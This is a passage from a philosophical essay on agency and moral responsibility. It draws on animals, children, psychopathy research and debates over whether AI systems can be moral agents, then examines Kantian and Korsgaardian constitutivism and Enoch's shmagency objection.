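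The well-known timings are also less certain than they seem. In 2021 Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese combined the results of experiments like Libet's and found much the same order of events as Libet had. But only six studies had measured the time between the brain activity and the conscious intention, and the combined estimate was very uncertain.

Even if Libet was right about the timing, his volunteers still moved their wrists on purpose. They flexed their wrists because they had understood the instructions and agreed to follow them before the spot of light started moving. His results bear on whether a conscious urge sets off each movement, but an action doesn't need such an urge. Davidson thought that a cook who adds a spice to a stew to improve the taste could be acting intentionally without being aware of any such reasoning at the time.

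## Must an agent be morally responsible?

A dog waits until the family is in the garden, then pulls the roast off the kitchen counter. It wanted the meat, and it may have waited because somebody shouted at it last time. The dog has clearly acted. The family may be furious, but they don't think it has wronged them, as a dinner guest would have by stealing the roast. A one-year-old who hits his sister with a wooden spoon is treated much the same way. His parents take the spoon away and say "no", but they would think it very odd if a neighbour called him cruel.

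These two cases show that something can act without being morally responsible for what it does. People hold the opposite view partly because they confuse three questions: whether something acted, whether moral standards apply to it at all, and whether it deserves blame for this particular act. The dog acted, but moral standards don't apply to it. People can still wrong the dog, which makes it what philosophers call a moral patient. Now suppose the dinner guest took the roast because the host's teenage son told him it was a present. Moral standards do apply to the guest, and he took something that wasn't his, but he isn't to blame.

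Philosophers have not always kept these questions apart. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, finds "moral agent" standing for as many as eight different ideas, among them having moral obligations, deserving praise and blame, and acting competently in moral matters. Semler proposes two terms instead. A deontic moral agent can do wrong. A responsible moral agent can also deserve blame for it. To do wrong, something must be able to act on mental states such as beliefs and desires, and it must have moral concepts. To deserve blame, it must also be able to respond to moral reasons and understand why they matter. This is how some of Semler's examples come out:

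| Case | Acts | Can do wrong | Can deserve blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice on the pavement injures a pedestrian | No | No | No |
| A lion kills a gazelle | Yes | No | No |
| Lennie, in *Of Mice and Men*, kills a woman | Yes | Yes | No |
| An ordinary adult steals a colleague's dog | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lennie, a strong man with a serious cognitive impairment, unintentionally kills small animals and finally a woman. He knows to some extent that he has done something bad, but he doesn't understand it well enough to deserve blame.

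A critic could say that Lennie is only slightly responsible, and that no separate category is needed. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, whereas something either is or isn't the kind of thing that can do wrong. But having moral concepts also seems to come in degrees, which makes this distinction less clear-cut. Semler describes a toddler who shares his toys only so that other children will play with him, and who would stop if refusing got him more playtime. He has no moral concepts yet. But Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, reports that by the age of three, children reliably say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. The one-year-old with the spoon can't do wrong in Semler's sense and the three-year-old at the chessboard probably can, and at some ages in between there may be no definite answer. Even so, the dog and the dinner guest are clear cases,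 and a vague boundary can still separate them.

The guilty look many dogs have after stealing food is poor evidence that they know they have done wrong. In 2009 Alexandra Horowitz had the owners of 14 dogs tell their dogs not to eat a treat and then leave the room. Some dogs then ate the treat and others never got the chance, and Horowitz sometimes misled the owners about which had happened. The dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat.

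### When resentment makes sense

In his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", the British philosopher P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through the feelings people have about how others treat them. If someone treads on a man's hand, it hurts just as much whether or not it was deliberate, but he will resent it only if he thinks the other person acted out of malice or didn't care. Strawson counted resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings among the reactive attitudes, which are reactions to the goodwill, ill will or indifference people show in what they do. They also include indignation, which people feel when the victim is someone else, and guilt, which they feel about their own conduct.

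Strawson noticed that resentment can be misplaced for two reasons. The person may have an excuse, such as having slipped or not known that someone's hand was under his foot. An excuse shows that he meant no harm on this occasion, but he is still as answerable as anyone else for what he does later. Or he may be exempt, perhaps because he is a small child or has a severe mental illness. An exemption applies to the person and not just to the act. People then tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see him as someone they have to manage, treat or train. They may still fear or love him, but they don't resent him.

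We can exempt someone from resentment without denying that he acts. For example, parents might put the wooden spoons on a high shelf because they expect their son to go looking for one. But taking the objective attitude toward something, which means treating it as a thing to be managed, doesn't prove that it is an agent, since people also manage floods.

Strawson also thought that proof of determinism would not, and should not, lead people to give up resentment. A harder problem for judging cases is that resentment can be misplaced. People swear at printers, and a grieving family may hate a man whose psychosis made him kill. So we need to know when resentment is fitting, not just when people feel it. Strawson's rough answer was that it is fitting towards those who can take part in ordinary adult relationships. He said little about which abilities that takes, except that children acquire them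 gradually. He suggested that as they do, their parents' scolding changes from a rehearsal of blame into genuine blame.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza tried to say what the missing ability is. They hold that people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that is their own and that responds moderately well to reasons. They look at the process that actually produced the action because they agree with Frankfurt that a person can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise.

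Responding to reasons has two parts, and they set a different standard for each. The first, receptivity, is the ability to recognise reasons. Suppose a woman steals a coat from a shop. To be receptive enough, she must be able to recognise a range of reasons for leaving the coat alone, and these must form a pattern that other people can make sense of. If she thought a £50 fine was a good enough reason not to steal but a £500 fine wasn't, something would be wrong with her grasp of reasons. She must also be able to recognise some moral reasons, such as that the shop assistant will have to pay for the coat.

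Reactivity is the ability to act on the reasons one recognises. The standard for it is very low, since the woman meets it if there is even one possible situation in which the same process is at work, she has a good enough reason not to steal, and she leaves the coat for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza argue that a process that can react to one reason can react to any. They need a low standard because people often know what they should do and don't do it. If that showed that they couldn't react to reasons, weakness of will would always be an excuse.

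Alfred Mele argued in 2000 that Fischer and Ravizza require too little reactivity to reasons. He described a man whose fear of going outside is so strong that he has stayed at home for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding next door. He would leave only if the house were on fire. Since a fire would get him out, he seems to count as responsible for missing the wedding, which is harsh. Fischer and Ravizza could say that a fire would set off a different process in him, but they have no general method for telling when two processes are the same. Mele's example is a good reason to require more reactivity than they do, at least from people with phobias and addictions.

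The dog meets most of these conditions. It left the roast alone while the family was in the kitchen, so it can recognise a risk and act accordingly. But all its reasons concern what will happen to it, or perhaps whether its owner is pleased. It can't see that the roast belongs to someone else or that eight people have lost their dinner. On this account, the dog can act on reasons but lacks moral ones, so a creature can be an agent without being morally responsible.

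Semler thinks that responding to moral reasons is not enough for responsibility, and uses Huckleberry Finn to explain why. Nomy Arpaly argued that Huck responds to the right moral reasons when he protects Jim, even though he believes he is doing wrong. Semler agrees but denies that Huck deserves praise, because Huck doesn't understand why protecting Jim is right. This seems too strict. Many kind adults probably couldn't explain how their reasons for being kind fit together, and people praise them anyway. Semler requires only the capacity for moral understanding, which most adults presumably have, but Huck is a bright teenager and seems to have much of it too.

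### Ten men in a secure hospital

Psychopaths, as philosophers usually describe them, make plans and know the rules but feel little for other people. Whether they are responsible by Fischer and Ravizza's standard depends mainly on receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons. If psychopaths recognise moral reasons but don't care about them, they meet the low requirement for reactivity, because they react to other reasons all the time. If they can't recognise moral reasons at all, then like the dog, they aren't responsible by this standard.

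The psychologist Robert Blair tested something close to this in 1995. He used a task that developmental psychologists had designed to test whether children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Participants hear about a child who breaks a rule at school, for example by hitting another child or talking in class. They say whether it was wrong, and then whether it would still be wrong if the teacher had allowed it. Most people say that talking would then be fine but hitting would not.

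Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths in secure hospitals and to ten other inmates. He identified the psychopaths from their files with the Psychopathy Checklist, which clinicians score from 0 to 40, commonly with a threshold of 25 or 30. The psychopaths' adjusted average was 31.6. As Blair predicted, they failed as a group to distinguish the two kinds of rule. They were also less likely than the other inmates to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why something was wrong. Many philosophers took these results as evidence that psychopaths don't understand morality.

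This evidence was weak. Sackris points out in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that only six of the ten failed to draw the distinction. They also didn't make the mistake Blair expected, which was to treat hitting like talking in class, as something a teacher could permit. Instead, they tended to say that talking in class was wrong whatever the teacher said. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed so that the hospital would release them. If so, their answers didn't show what they believed about rules.

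Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, redesigned the task so that prisoners would gain nothing by calling everything wrong to make a good impression. They gave 109 prisoners a list of offences, told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to say which half. Total scores on the psychopathy checklist did not predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some of the narrower traits that the checklist measures did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to infer that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

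Levy objects that the new task tests whether prisoners can work out which offences other people regard as wrong regardless of the rules, which an anthropologist can do for a community whose morality she thinks is nonsense. Telling the prisoners that exactly half the offences belonged in each group also made the task easier. Prisoners who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist, which covers traits such as callousness and lack of guilt, did do worse. Levy's objection limits what the 2012 study shows about psychopaths' own convictions, but it doesn't show that the 1995 study was right, since its participants may not have given their own views either.

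Later results tend to contradict Blair's finding, though Sackris's claim that attempts to replicate it have failed "without exception" is too strong. Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam found in 2010 that adolescents with psychopathic traits could tell moral offences from conventional ones, but didn't reliably use the teacher's permission to distinguish them. In 2020, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues reviewed 25 years of research and concluded that psychopaths seemed as capable of moral judgement as comparison groups.

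Sackris also argues more generally that it should be impossible to lose the ability to make moral judgements and keep the ability to make others, because brain research suggests that people use the same abilities for both. That doesn't quite follow, because damage to a general ability can do most of its harm in one area. For example, people who lose their hearing for high notes stop hearing birdsong long before they stop hearing traffic, although no part of the ear is specifically for birdsong. The argument does make a broken "moral centre" in the brain less likely, and researchers haven't so far agreed on one.

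### Whether psychopaths lack empathy

Much of the case for excusing psychopaths rests on the belief that they lack empathy. In 1997 Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic men, all in custody for murder or manslaughter, and measured their skin conductance, which rises with arousal. The men responded less than other prisoners to crying faces, but just as much to a shark's open mouth or a coiled snake.

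Most of the research since 1980 has found no such difference. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review by Larsen and colleagues of 66 studies with 5,711 participants. Only 182 (11%) of the studies' 1,672 results on psychopathy and empathy were statistically significant.

If psychopathy had nothing to do with empathy, about 5% of the results, or 84, should have been significant by chance. There were 182, although the reviewers suspect that researchers got many of them by trying several analyses. About 11% of the results were significant in the studies with enough participants to detect an effect reliably, against 19% in the others. If the main problem were that small studies missed a real difference, the larger studies should have had the higher percentage.

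Many of the tests asked people to recognise emotions in photographs, but someone can recognise an emotion without caring about it, as a torturer does with fear. Others relied on questionnaires, which psychopaths may answer falsely, since pathological lying is one of the traits on the checklist. The research therefore doesn't prove that psychopaths feel for others as much as anyone else does, but it does show that a high checklist score is a bad reason to tell a court that someone has no empathy. Larsen (2025), in *Psychopathy Unmasked*, wants courts to stop using the diagnosis altogether, and says that people who have it are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders.

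The psychopath philosophers describe, who understands everything except why he shouldn't hurt people, may therefore be much rarer than people diagnosed with psychopathy. Philosophers can still use him as an imaginary case, as they use Homer's gods or a man with a device in his brain, but they can't assume that many prisoners fit the description.

### To blame or not, he acts

Levy thinks that such a psychopath, if he exists, deserves much less blame than other offenders because of his ignorance. He knows the rules against violence only as an anthropologist knows the rules of the people she studies. If he lived in a slave-owning society and didn't bother to help hunt down a runaway slave, he would be breaking a local rule but would hardly deserve blame. Breaking a rule that really is moral looks just the same to him.

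Other philosophers would blame a psychopath because he cares so little about his victims. If he stabs a woman for her purse, he knows that it hurts her, but he cares more about the purse. Levy accepts that a psychopath can know this and deliberately ignore it, but thinks it is worse to ignore someone's pain when one understands that it is a moral reason to stop. The two sides disagree about whether people deserve blame for disregarding others if they could never have seen what was wrong with it. A swimmer doesn't resent a shark, even though it disregards her completely. The psychopath knows much more about his victim than a shark does, including that she would beg him to stop, but it is hard to say whether that is enough to make him blameworthy.

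Levy's second argument starts from the idea that killing or injuring persons is especially bad because it interferes with their plans for their lives. Some psychopaths have trouble imagining their own future. One prisoner told interviewers he was going to be a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of these jobs. Levy argues that someone like this doesn't fully understand what it is to have plans for a life, so he can't intend the special harm of ruining someone else's. Levy admits that the argument doesn't apply to psychopaths who plan successfully, and some of his evidence comes from a study of people who weren't psychopaths.

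Neither argument gives any reason to think that psychopaths don't act. Levy says that they can intend harm and that they use violence to get what they want. Semler, who thinks psychopaths may not deserve blame, still thinks they can act intentionally. Kent Kiehl, one of the psychologists behind the 2012 study, testified for the defence at the sentencing of the murderer Brian Dugan in 2009. He described someone like Dugan to the jury as making choices, though emotion might not inform them in the usual way.

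This fits Davidson's criterion, which requires only that a person did the thing intentionally under some description. If Levy is right, a psychopath who kills a man for his car may not be intentionally ending a life full of plans. But he is intentionally pulling the trigger and getting the man out of the driving seat, and that makes him the agent of the killing. What he intended may affect how much he is to blame for the killing, but blaming him for it at all presupposes that he did it.

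### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders accepted in 2004 that something can be a moral agent without being responsible, and then lowered the requirements for moral agency much further than Semler would. Their paper "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" gives three conditions for being an agent:

- **Interactivity.** The thing and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy.** It can change its own state without something outside directly causing the change.
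- **Adaptability.** Its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, as when it learns from experience.

In their view, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no free will, feelings or any other mental states.

Whether something meets the three conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the choice of which features to observe. Their example is a machine that Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and contained coloured beads for the possible moves. An operator drew a bead to choose each move, and after the game added beads for moves that had led to a win or removed beads for moves that had led to a loss. The machine seems to adapt if an observer sees only the games, because its play improves. But an observer who also sees the procedure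 for adding and removing beads finds that it never changes, so at that level the machine isn't adaptable and isn't an agent.

Floridi and Sanders use a search-and-rescue dog to argue that something can be a moral agent without being morally responsible. The dog saves people buried under snow. For the dog it is a game, and nobody could hold it morally responsible. But it is the source of something morally good, and they think that is enough to make it a moral agent. They call such an agent accountable but not responsible. If a program keeps causing harm, people can correct it, disconnect it or delete it without deciding whether it deserves this.

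These authors use "accountable" in different senses. Floridi and Sanders call something accountable if it is the source of good or evil. Semler, like many philosophers, calls people accountable if they can deserve blame, which is almost exactly what Floridi and Sanders mean by "responsible."

Deborah Johnson replied in 2006 that computer systems can't be moral agents because they have no mental states, including the intention to act. Their behaviour may have internal causes and may injure people, but an action has to come from an intention. She didn't consider them morally neutral, like ice on a pavement, because designers and users build their own intentions into them, which makes the systems part of what those people do. She worried that calling a system a moral agent would draw attention away from its designers and users.

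Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that moral agents must be conscious. A moral agent has to choose freely and know right from wrong, and Himma thought that only a conscious being could do either. He added that praise and punishment make little sense for something that can't feel them. Even if that is correct, it concerns who can deserve blame and doesn't show that only conscious beings can do wrong. Semler rejects the claim that moral agents must be conscious, but agrees with Johnson that they must have mental states, and concluded in January 2025 that the AI systems of the time had none.

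Much of the argument would disappear if both sides avoided the term "moral agent". Floridi, Sanders and Johnson agree that a program can cause harm, that people should fix it, and that the program isn't to blame. They still disagree about whether it can do wrong or only do damage. By the three conditions, even the human immune system seems to be a moral agent, at least at some level of abstraction. It interacts with germs, changes without outside prompting, and learns from past infections, and it can save someone's life or kill them through an allergic reaction. Floridi and Sanders could accept that it is a moral agent, but a doctor would learn from the label only that it can help or harm the patient. People normally mean more than this when they say that someone did wrong, and Semler's requirement that a moral agent have moral concepts captures some of what they mean.

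### Answering for oneself

Anscombe's account of intentional action gives some support to the view that a real agent must be able to answer for itself, but it doesn't require this. She picked out intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and a dog that takes a roast can't answer that question. But she thought that animals could have intentions they couldn't express, and the dog's family can say why it took the roast.

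The idea that only those who can answer for themselves act also makes it hard to describe how children grow up. At one, a boy hits his sister because she has his spoon. At five he does it again, but can now explain himself and say sorry. On this view he did nothing the first time, although he wanted the same thing and swung his arm just as deliberately. It is simpler to say that he hit her twice and learned in between to answer for it. His parents taught him partly by asking "Why did you do that?" long before he could reply.

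Kahl makes a narrower version of the claim about AI systems in a recent article. He accepts that engineers may call a system "agentic" if it carries out tasks autonomously, but denies that this makes it an agent in the sense that matters for responsibility, authority and governance. He thinks that kind of agency comes from having to choose between mutually exclusive futures while remaining a single judge of what matters. For example, a woman who can either train as a surgeon or take over her parents' farm has to decide by standards that she will go on living with. Planning and optimising presuppose such standards but don't create them. A system that works to external standards may therefore do excellent work without being the author of its goals. In an earlier version of the article, Kahl says the same of systems that people can reset or replace.

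Responsibility shouldn't require an agent to have invented its own standards. The woman's standards can be her own even if they came from other people, just as the soldier's goal of holding the bridge can be his. The question is then whether a system can adopt and revise its standards as she can. It is also doubtful that being resettable rules out responsibility. If surgeons could return a man's brain to its state last Tuesday, he would still be responsible for what he did this morning. Kahl is more persuasive when he argues that a system's ability to work alone for hours is no evidence that it can take the blame when the work goes wrong.

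But we can sometimes govern things that can't answer for themselves. Laws on dangerous dogs make owners liable and require muzzles and fences, and they would be pointless if dogs didn't do things on their own. CSIS's *Lost in Definition*, written about AI in national security, similarly calls for governments to specify what authority each system has, which tasks it can handle alone, and who is responsible for its mistakes. Semler imagines a bank manager who puts a giraffe in charge of security, and the giraffe walks off with the money. We can blame the manager and not the giraffe, which has no idea of property, while still accepting that the giraffe took the money.

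## Does acting commit an agent to moral standards?

A dog can take a roast without doing wrong, so moral standards don't apply to everything that acts. Immanuel Kant would have agreed about the dog, but he thought morality binds any being with both reason and a will. Some recent philosophers argue for a similar conclusion from the nature of action.

*Constructing Our Moral World* (2023), a thesis on Kantian ethics, explains that if morality follows from the conditions of action itself, it applies to all agents, whatever they want. A thief might object that morality is like the rules of chess, which matter only to people who have some reason to play. But if the argument is right, he would have committed himself to moral standards by any action, including stealing.

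### Kant on freedom and law

Kant makes his argument in the third part of the *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785, put into plainer English by Jonathan Bennett in 2005). He starts from the idea that the will is a kind of cause. When a woman decides to repay a loan and does so, her will brings about the repayment. Her will is free if it can do this without anything outside it determining what it does. Kant counts even her desires as outside influences, because they don't come from her reason.

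He also thinks that causes always work according to laws, so a free will that followed no law would be absurd. But if the law came from outside, the will wouldn't be free. So the will must give itself its own law, and Kant calls this autonomy. This law can't depend on anything the woman happens to want, so it can require only that the rule she acts on, her "maxim", could be a law for everyone. This requirement is the categorical imperative, Kant's basic principle of morality. He concludes that "a free will and a will under moral laws are identical".

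Earlier in the book, Kant describes a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. His maxim could not be a law for everyone, because if everybody short of money made such promises, nobody would believe them or lend the money.

Kant argues that someone making up her mind can't regard her judgement as the product of an outside impulse, since she would then think that the impulse was deciding and not her reason. She has to think of herself as free, and Kant holds that the laws that would bind a free being therefore bind her too, though he doesn't try to prove that people are free.

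Kant worried that he was arguing in a circle by saying that people are free because morality binds them and that morality binds them because they are free. He answered that people can see themselves in two ways, as parts of nature driven by desires and as reasoners independent of those desires. He added that even the most malicious villain wishes he were honest and kind, and that in wishing this the villain sees himself as a reasoner independent of his desires.

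The argument is weakest where it moves from a law of one's own to a law for everyone. A woman could live by a rule of never lending money to relatives without thinking that anyone else should follow it. Kant would say that her rule depends on her desire for a quiet life and so isn't purely her own. But if she sets aside everything she wants, she might be left with no law at all, rather than the moral law, and no reason to do anything.

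Henry Sidgwick raised another problem in 1888. If a free will is one that follows the moral law, then people who do wrong aren't acting freely, and it seems unfair to blame them. Kant can reply that being "under" a law is different from obeying it, just as a speeding driver is still subject to the speed limit. He still has to explain how someone can break the law of their own will and yet be the one who acts.

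### Korsgaard's argument

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to explain this in *Self-Constitution* (2009). She is a constitutivist, which means that she derives standards for agents from what makes something an agent in the first place. Her argument is long, but its main steps are roughly these:

1. To act is to make yourself the cause of some end.
2. An action must therefore come from you as a whole, and not just from some force working in you or on you.
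3. Human beings are aware of their desires and can ask whether to act on them. They need principles to settle this, and they become unified agents by choosing on principle.
4. To be the *cause* of an end, you must take the means to it. This is the hypothetical imperative.
5. To be the cause *yourself*, you must act on a principle that you are willing to apply in every relevantly similar case. This is the categorical imperative.
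6. The principle must hold for all rational beings, because reasons have to be ones that people can share. This turns the categorical imperative into the moral law.
7. So anyone who acts in the human way is committed to the moral law.

The fifth step depends on an argument against what Korsgaard calls particularistic willing. Suppose a woman writes to her sister because her sister is ill. She decides that the illness is a good enough reason now, but that her decision has no implications for any other occasion, not even five minutes later. Korsgaard thinks there would then be no difference between the woman choosing to act on her concern and the concern simply moving her. To be something over and above her desires, she must treat the illness as a reason that would count again in similar circumstances. She can still make exceptions, for example if the house catches fire.

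Korsgaard's account explains well what it takes to stand behind a decision, but it is less convincing about what it takes to act. Frankfurt's wanton addict, who doesn't care which of his desires moves him, still compares dealers' prices and saves up. Korsgaard could say that he acts in a lesser way, but then her argument starts from a demanding kind of action that not everyone has to perform.

### Badly built houses

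If action requires the moral law, it may seem that nobody could act badly. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* says that one of Korsgaard's three main tasks is to explain how immoral action is possible. The other two are to derive the principles of practical reason from agency and to derive morality from those principles.

Korsgaard answers by comparing an action to a house. Houses are for shelter, so a house with a leaking roof is still a house, but a bad one by a standard that applies to it just because it is a house. The function of action, she argues, is to make the agent into a unified whole, which she calls self-constitution, and a bad action does this badly. She concludes that only morally good action can fully serve that function.

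Korsgaard takes her examples of failure from Plato's *Republic*, which compares defective people to badly governed cities. Plato's democratic person follows whichever desire comes along. Korsgaard imagines a student called Jeremy who sits down to revise for an exam, feels restless, and goes for a walk. He goes into a bookshop to look at a book, but before he finds it a friend invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking the beer, and his head hurts too much for him to study. Each choice made some sense, but he has achieved almost nothing. Plato's tyrannical person has the opposite problem, because a single obsession organises his whole life.

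Jeremy shows why people need some unity to get anything done. But he also acts throughout the evening, since he walks, goes into the shop, and leaves the bar on purpose. Berdini (2017) makes a related objection in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed*, arguing that so-called disorders of agency are genuine cases of agency and that Korsgaard's norms are neither necessary nor sufficient to account for them.

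Kohler (2021), in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals*, writes that Korsgaard takes self-constitution to be the standard for animal as well as human agency. An animal's principles, however, are supplied by its instincts. A spider that runs towards a moth in its web is keeping itself going as a spider, without having to ask whether it should. It never reaches the third step of the argument, so the moral law doesn't apply to it. Even if every step is sound, then, Korsgaard has tied morality only to reflective agency, not to agency in general.

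### Making sense and overcoming challenges

Other constitutivists start from weaker premises and draw weaker conclusions. David Velleman, who argued that a desire to act on reasons plays the role of the agent, thinks that people who act always aim to do what makes sense to them. He describes someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't think what he is doing there and stops until he remembers. In *Symposium on How We Get Along*, Velleman adds that making sense isn't enough, because the person must also have some motive for what he does.

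One of his critics there, Clark, doubts that anyone needs such a general aim. A man looking for his glasses doesn't also aim to find things in general. Similarly, a person could want each action to make sense as it comes up without aiming to be intelligible overall.

Velleman thinks this aim favours morality indirectly, because people who live together find it easier to understand themselves if they also make sense to one another. He doesn't claim that it makes people moral. Making sense to one another may well favour morality among neighbours in a peaceful town, but members of a criminal gang can also understand one another very well.

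Paul Katsafanas takes his version from Nietzsche. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, summarises it as the claim that agents must structure their activities so that they constantly overcome challenges. This fits people who do crosswords, since they could fill in the grid much faster by copying the answers. It fits less well with Hornsby's office worker, who buys an evening paper on her way to the bus and is presumably glad if there is no queue. The burglar who can open any safe in two minutes could meet the standard by looking for safes that are harder to open.

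### Why not be a shmagent?

The best-known objection to all these theories comes from the philosopher David Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*. He is willing to grant that action has a constitutive aim and that standards follow from it, but he imagines someone who accepts this and doesn't care. If agents must aim at self-constitution, this person says, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is a non-agent who is very like an agent but lacks that aim, and who performs "shmactions" instead of actions.

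Enoch compares agency to chess. Playing chess requires trying to checkmate the opponent, and this aim makes some moves correct and others mistakes. But Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, points out that if the building is about to collapse, a player should leave, even if advancing the rook is the correct move. She has a reason to follow the rules of chess only if she has a reason to play.

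Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. Constitutivists can show only that if someone has a reason to be an agent, they have a reason to follow the standards of agency. That first reason would have to come from somewhere else, so constitutivism can't fully explain why anyone ought to do anything. Enoch's follow-up paper, *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), argues that without such a reason the standards may be as arbitrary as any desire a person happens to have.

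### No way out of the game

The usual reply is that people can't step outside agency to ask whether to take part in it, as they can with a chess game. Ferrero (2009) gives two reasons for this in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*. Agency includes every other activity, because anyone who plays chess, or gives it up on purpose, is acting. It is also "closed" under reflection, because a person who considers whether to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. A chess player, by contrast, can stop playing while she considers whether chess is worth her time.

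On this view, a shmagent who argues with Korsgaard is really an agent. A true shmagent might make the same sounds, but Ferrero thinks those sounds would matter no more than a parrot's recitation of Enoch's speech.

Enoch first answers that being unable to avoid something doesn't give it authority. A man who has fallen off a cliff can't stop falling, but that doesn't mean he ought to fall. Enoch also suggests that the shmagent could take part in agency under protest, without accepting its aims as his own. Ferrero replies that someone can go through the motions of chess without really playing, but going through the motions of acting is still acting, because pretending is something people do on purpose.

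In his later paper, Enoch says that it doesn't matter whether anyone could be a shmagent. He imagines a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that philosophers should write only books. She may look silly, but if her argument is good, other philosophers who write papers still have a problem. This is a fair point, but it requires an argument against agency, and the shmagent has only expressed indifference to it.

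Silverstein defends constitutivism but rejects the claim that agency is inescapable, since people escape it every night by falling asleep. They can also leave agency on purpose, even though they must act to do so, just as Silverstein can leave his office even though he must first do something in it.

Silverstein thinks the shmagent's question is ambiguous. An agent can sensibly ask whether to stop being one, for example when deciding whether to have a general anaesthetic, and the standards of agency can sometimes support doing so. Those standards still apply to her, just as a law recommending that people leave a country is still law there. If the question is about something that isn't an agent, he thinks it makes no sense, because only things that can act on reasons have reasons to do anything. Inventing the word "raction" for what rocks do wouldn't give rocks reasons for raction.

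Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, also denies that constitutivists need to worry about whether there is a reason to be an agent. Leffler (2019), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, agrees that agents who try to become shmagents defeat themselves, but thinks this reply ignores shmagents who are already outside agency. Leffler concludes that nobody has yet answered the objection.

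Silverstein's reply is the best of these, but it depends on a particular account of what reasons are. If a reason for action simply is something that bears on the constitutive aim of action, it is a mistake to ask for a further reason to have that aim. Silverstein says that Enoch allows for an explanation of this kind. The constitutivist still has to show that this account of reasons is true and that the aim has anything to do with morality.

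The reply helps least with that second task. The agency that Ferrero considers inescapable is the capacity to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them. Someone can do all this and still reject Korsgaard's sixth step. Walden reports that critics accuse constitutivists of switching between two ideas of agency, a general one that nobody can avoid and a more specific one that yields interesting standards but is optional. Elijah Millgram, whom Walden discusses, doubts that agency has one fixed nature. He compares theories of action to styles of computer programming, which people invented to solve particular problems. He thinks it would be crazy for programmers to argue about which style was metaphysically necessary.

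### The bookkeeper

A man keeps the accounts of a care home and has stolen from its residents for twenty years. He takes small sums from people whose families don't visit, and he has never come close to getting caught. He isn't impulsive like Jeremy, or obsessed with money. He spends what he steals on his children's education, sleeps well, and would do it again. Unlike Kant's villain, he has no wish to be more honest.

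| Requirement | Does the bookkeeper meet it? |
|---|---|
| Take the means to one's ends | Yes |
| Apply the same principle to oneself in similar cases | Yes |
| Do what makes sense to oneself | Yes |
| Overcome challenges | Yes, if the auditors are any good |
| Act only on principles that everyone could follow | No |

He fails the last requirement because his fraud works only if people generally trust bookkeepers. If everyone in his position stole, the care home would check every payment. But he has no plan to make everyone steal. He relies on other bookkeepers being honest, which is unfair but not inconsistent.

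Korsgaard's best argument against him concerns sharing reasons. She uses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He fears he will be more selfish when he is older, so he arranges to give the land away automatically and makes his wife promise not to let him cancel the arrangement. Korsgaard thinks the nobleman is at war with himself. To carry out any long-term plan, a person has to treat the reasons of their earlier and later selves as reasons they share.

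She thinks people have to do the same with each other. A teacher and a student arranging a meeting look for a time that suits both, and each treats the other's timetable as a reason that counts for both of them. In her view, reasons are shareable by nature, so the bookkeeper can't treat his own needs as reasons while ignoring the residents'.

But he can share reasons with some people and not with others. He plans for his own retirement, arranges meetings politely, and takes his children's needs as seriously as his own. He understands that the residents need their money, and decides to give that need no weight. This is callous, but it doesn't obviously make him less unified than an honest bookkeeper who worries every night about whether he is doing enough for others. Korsgaard could insist that real unity requires him to count everyone's reasons, but then she would be building morality into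 her idea of unity rather than deriving morality from it.

Her theory also implies that his thefts are less fully actions than honest bookkeeping would be. People usually think the opposite about planned crimes. A theft that someone planned for months seems more their own than one they commit in a panic, and courts often punish it more severely.

### Coherence without morality

The argument for standards of effective action is much stronger than the argument for morality. Suppose a man says he intends to bake bread, but never buys flour, never turns on the oven, and isn't bothered by this. At some point it is no longer true that he intends to bake bread. Having an end involves being at least somewhat disposed to take the means to it, so anyone with ends can be criticized for neglecting the means. An agent can still act while failing to meet this standard. A baker who forgets the yeast has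 acted, but has made a mistake given his own aim.

Without coherence over time, Jeremy could still act, but he couldn't pass an exam. People with long-term plans have good reason to want such coherence. Neither this standard nor the previous one determines what the plans should be. A bacterium also has a standard of success, since it can fail to stay alive, but nobody thinks this makes it answerable to morality.

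Kant can get from these standards to morality only if a law of one's own must be a law for everyone, and Korsgaard only if reasons must be shareable with everyone. Both claims are highly contested. Korsgaard distinguishes the categorical imperative from the moral law, so a reader who accepts her first five steps can still reject the sixth. *Kantian constitutivism and the limits of agency*, a thesis broadly sympathetic to Kant, reports that critics within the Kantian tradition often object to Korsgaard's interpretation of practical reason, while critics outside it often say that her account can't support categorical moral authority. Berdini, who wants to keep much of Korsgaard's theory, also argues against treating the standards of agency as moral ones.

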